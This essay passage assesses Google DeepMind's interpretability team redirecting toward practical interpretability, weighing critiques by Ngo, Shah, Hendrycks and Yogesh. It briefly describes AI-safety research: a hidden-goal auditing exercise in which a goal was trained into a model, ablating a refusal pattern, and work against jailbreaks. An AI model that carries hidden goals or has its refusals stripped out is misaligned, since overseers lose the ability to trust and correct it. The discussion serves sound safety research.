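The continuation test would compare the team's output in its new role with what its members could do elsewhere. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers across the field work on this practical kind of interpretability. That roughly measures the labor involved, but not what the researchers achieve or would achieve in other jobs, so it can't settle whether the redirection is justified. The redirection looks reasonable mainly because skilled people can move again if it goes badly.

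### Does important science need an impact route?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the reader who invited us to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of their work. He thinks that asking for a route to impact, a comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He wants more work that could teach us something fundamental about intelligence, and worries that practical interpretability may mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

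Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can greatly reduce the risks from AI. He also noted that much of what Ngo calls engineering would normally count as science. In its own answer, the team concedes more, accepting that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue them. But the team expects researchers to do too much of this work anyway, because they enjoy it, and so wants the next researcher to be more practical.

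One of the team's examples lends some support to Ngo's point about deadlines. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a pattern in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to it, which they could use to try to make the model harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. Google DeepMind allows more freedom to groups with excellent judgement and early access to new models, but it is hard to know in advance who has such judgement.

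Other researchers share Ngo's concern. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responded to the team by comparing interpretability today with the changes Venetian glassmaking went through in the 17th century.

Ngo's argument is a reason to reserve some money for open-ended research, but it isn't a particular reason to continue sparse autoencoder research. If nobody can predict where breakthroughs will come from, a new project may be as likely to produce one as an old project that has disappointed people.

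### Was the outcome foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing direction openly when most people do so quietly. He also called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems because he doubted it would work. He blames the field's long enthusiasm for interpretability partly on its habit of worshipping geniuses.

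The team admits part of this, saying that it made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had used practical tasks to measure its work. But a project that will probably fail can still be worth starting, like the staged project with a 0.2 chance of success. To show that starting was a mistake, Hendrycks would need to show that the chance of success was too low for the possible benefit, or that the field could have found out sooner and with fewer resources whether the work would succeed. The team's account supports the second claim better than the first.

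Whether people could have foreseen the problems with the first approach also matters little in deciding what to do with the tools and people now, but it does suggest whom to consult. A funder could ask sceptics who were right about the first approach to predict how the revised one will do, and record their predictions alongside the team's.

### Do practical metrics crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) criticizes the new direction itself. It argues that research can aim to understand a model or to improve a measurable result, and that a field that tries to do both will end up doing only the second. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but reviewers compare the results with those of researchers who don't do that work, so the projects that survive will be those that beat a baseline, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works.

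Yogesh's example is a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The developers warn that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may mention things that aren't there. Such a method might help with safety checks without explaining much.

Google DeepMind had already argued that a practical task can test understanding. In one example, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it. In another, a team that thinks an internal pattern makes a model refuse requests can test this by removing the pattern and seeing whether the refusals stop.

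These are good tests, but the hidden-goal exercise shows why Yogesh is worried. The investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, and Marks acknowledges that an ordinary search of the data was a good way to find the goal. People could succeed without understanding the model. A better version would withhold that data, or at least measure how much studying the model's internals adds to a search.

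This disagreement also affects the start test and the continuation test, because both depend on how a project's value is measured. If a project reveals how a model works but beats no baseline, a funder who wants understanding may pass it on either test, while one who wants better safety checks next year may fail it. If a team switches from measuring understanding to measuring improvement in safety checks when it changes direction, its old and new routes aren't directly comparable.

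It is also too early to say whether the redirection has paid off. In December 2025 the team believed its approach had proved more promising. But the Sonnet 4.5 result came from Anthropic, and the shutdown study shows only that the new approach can solve a fairly easy problem. Other researchers still hope to reverse-engineer models much more completely. In a few years, someone could give both groups the same misbehaving model and compare how well they explain it and how quickly they fix it.
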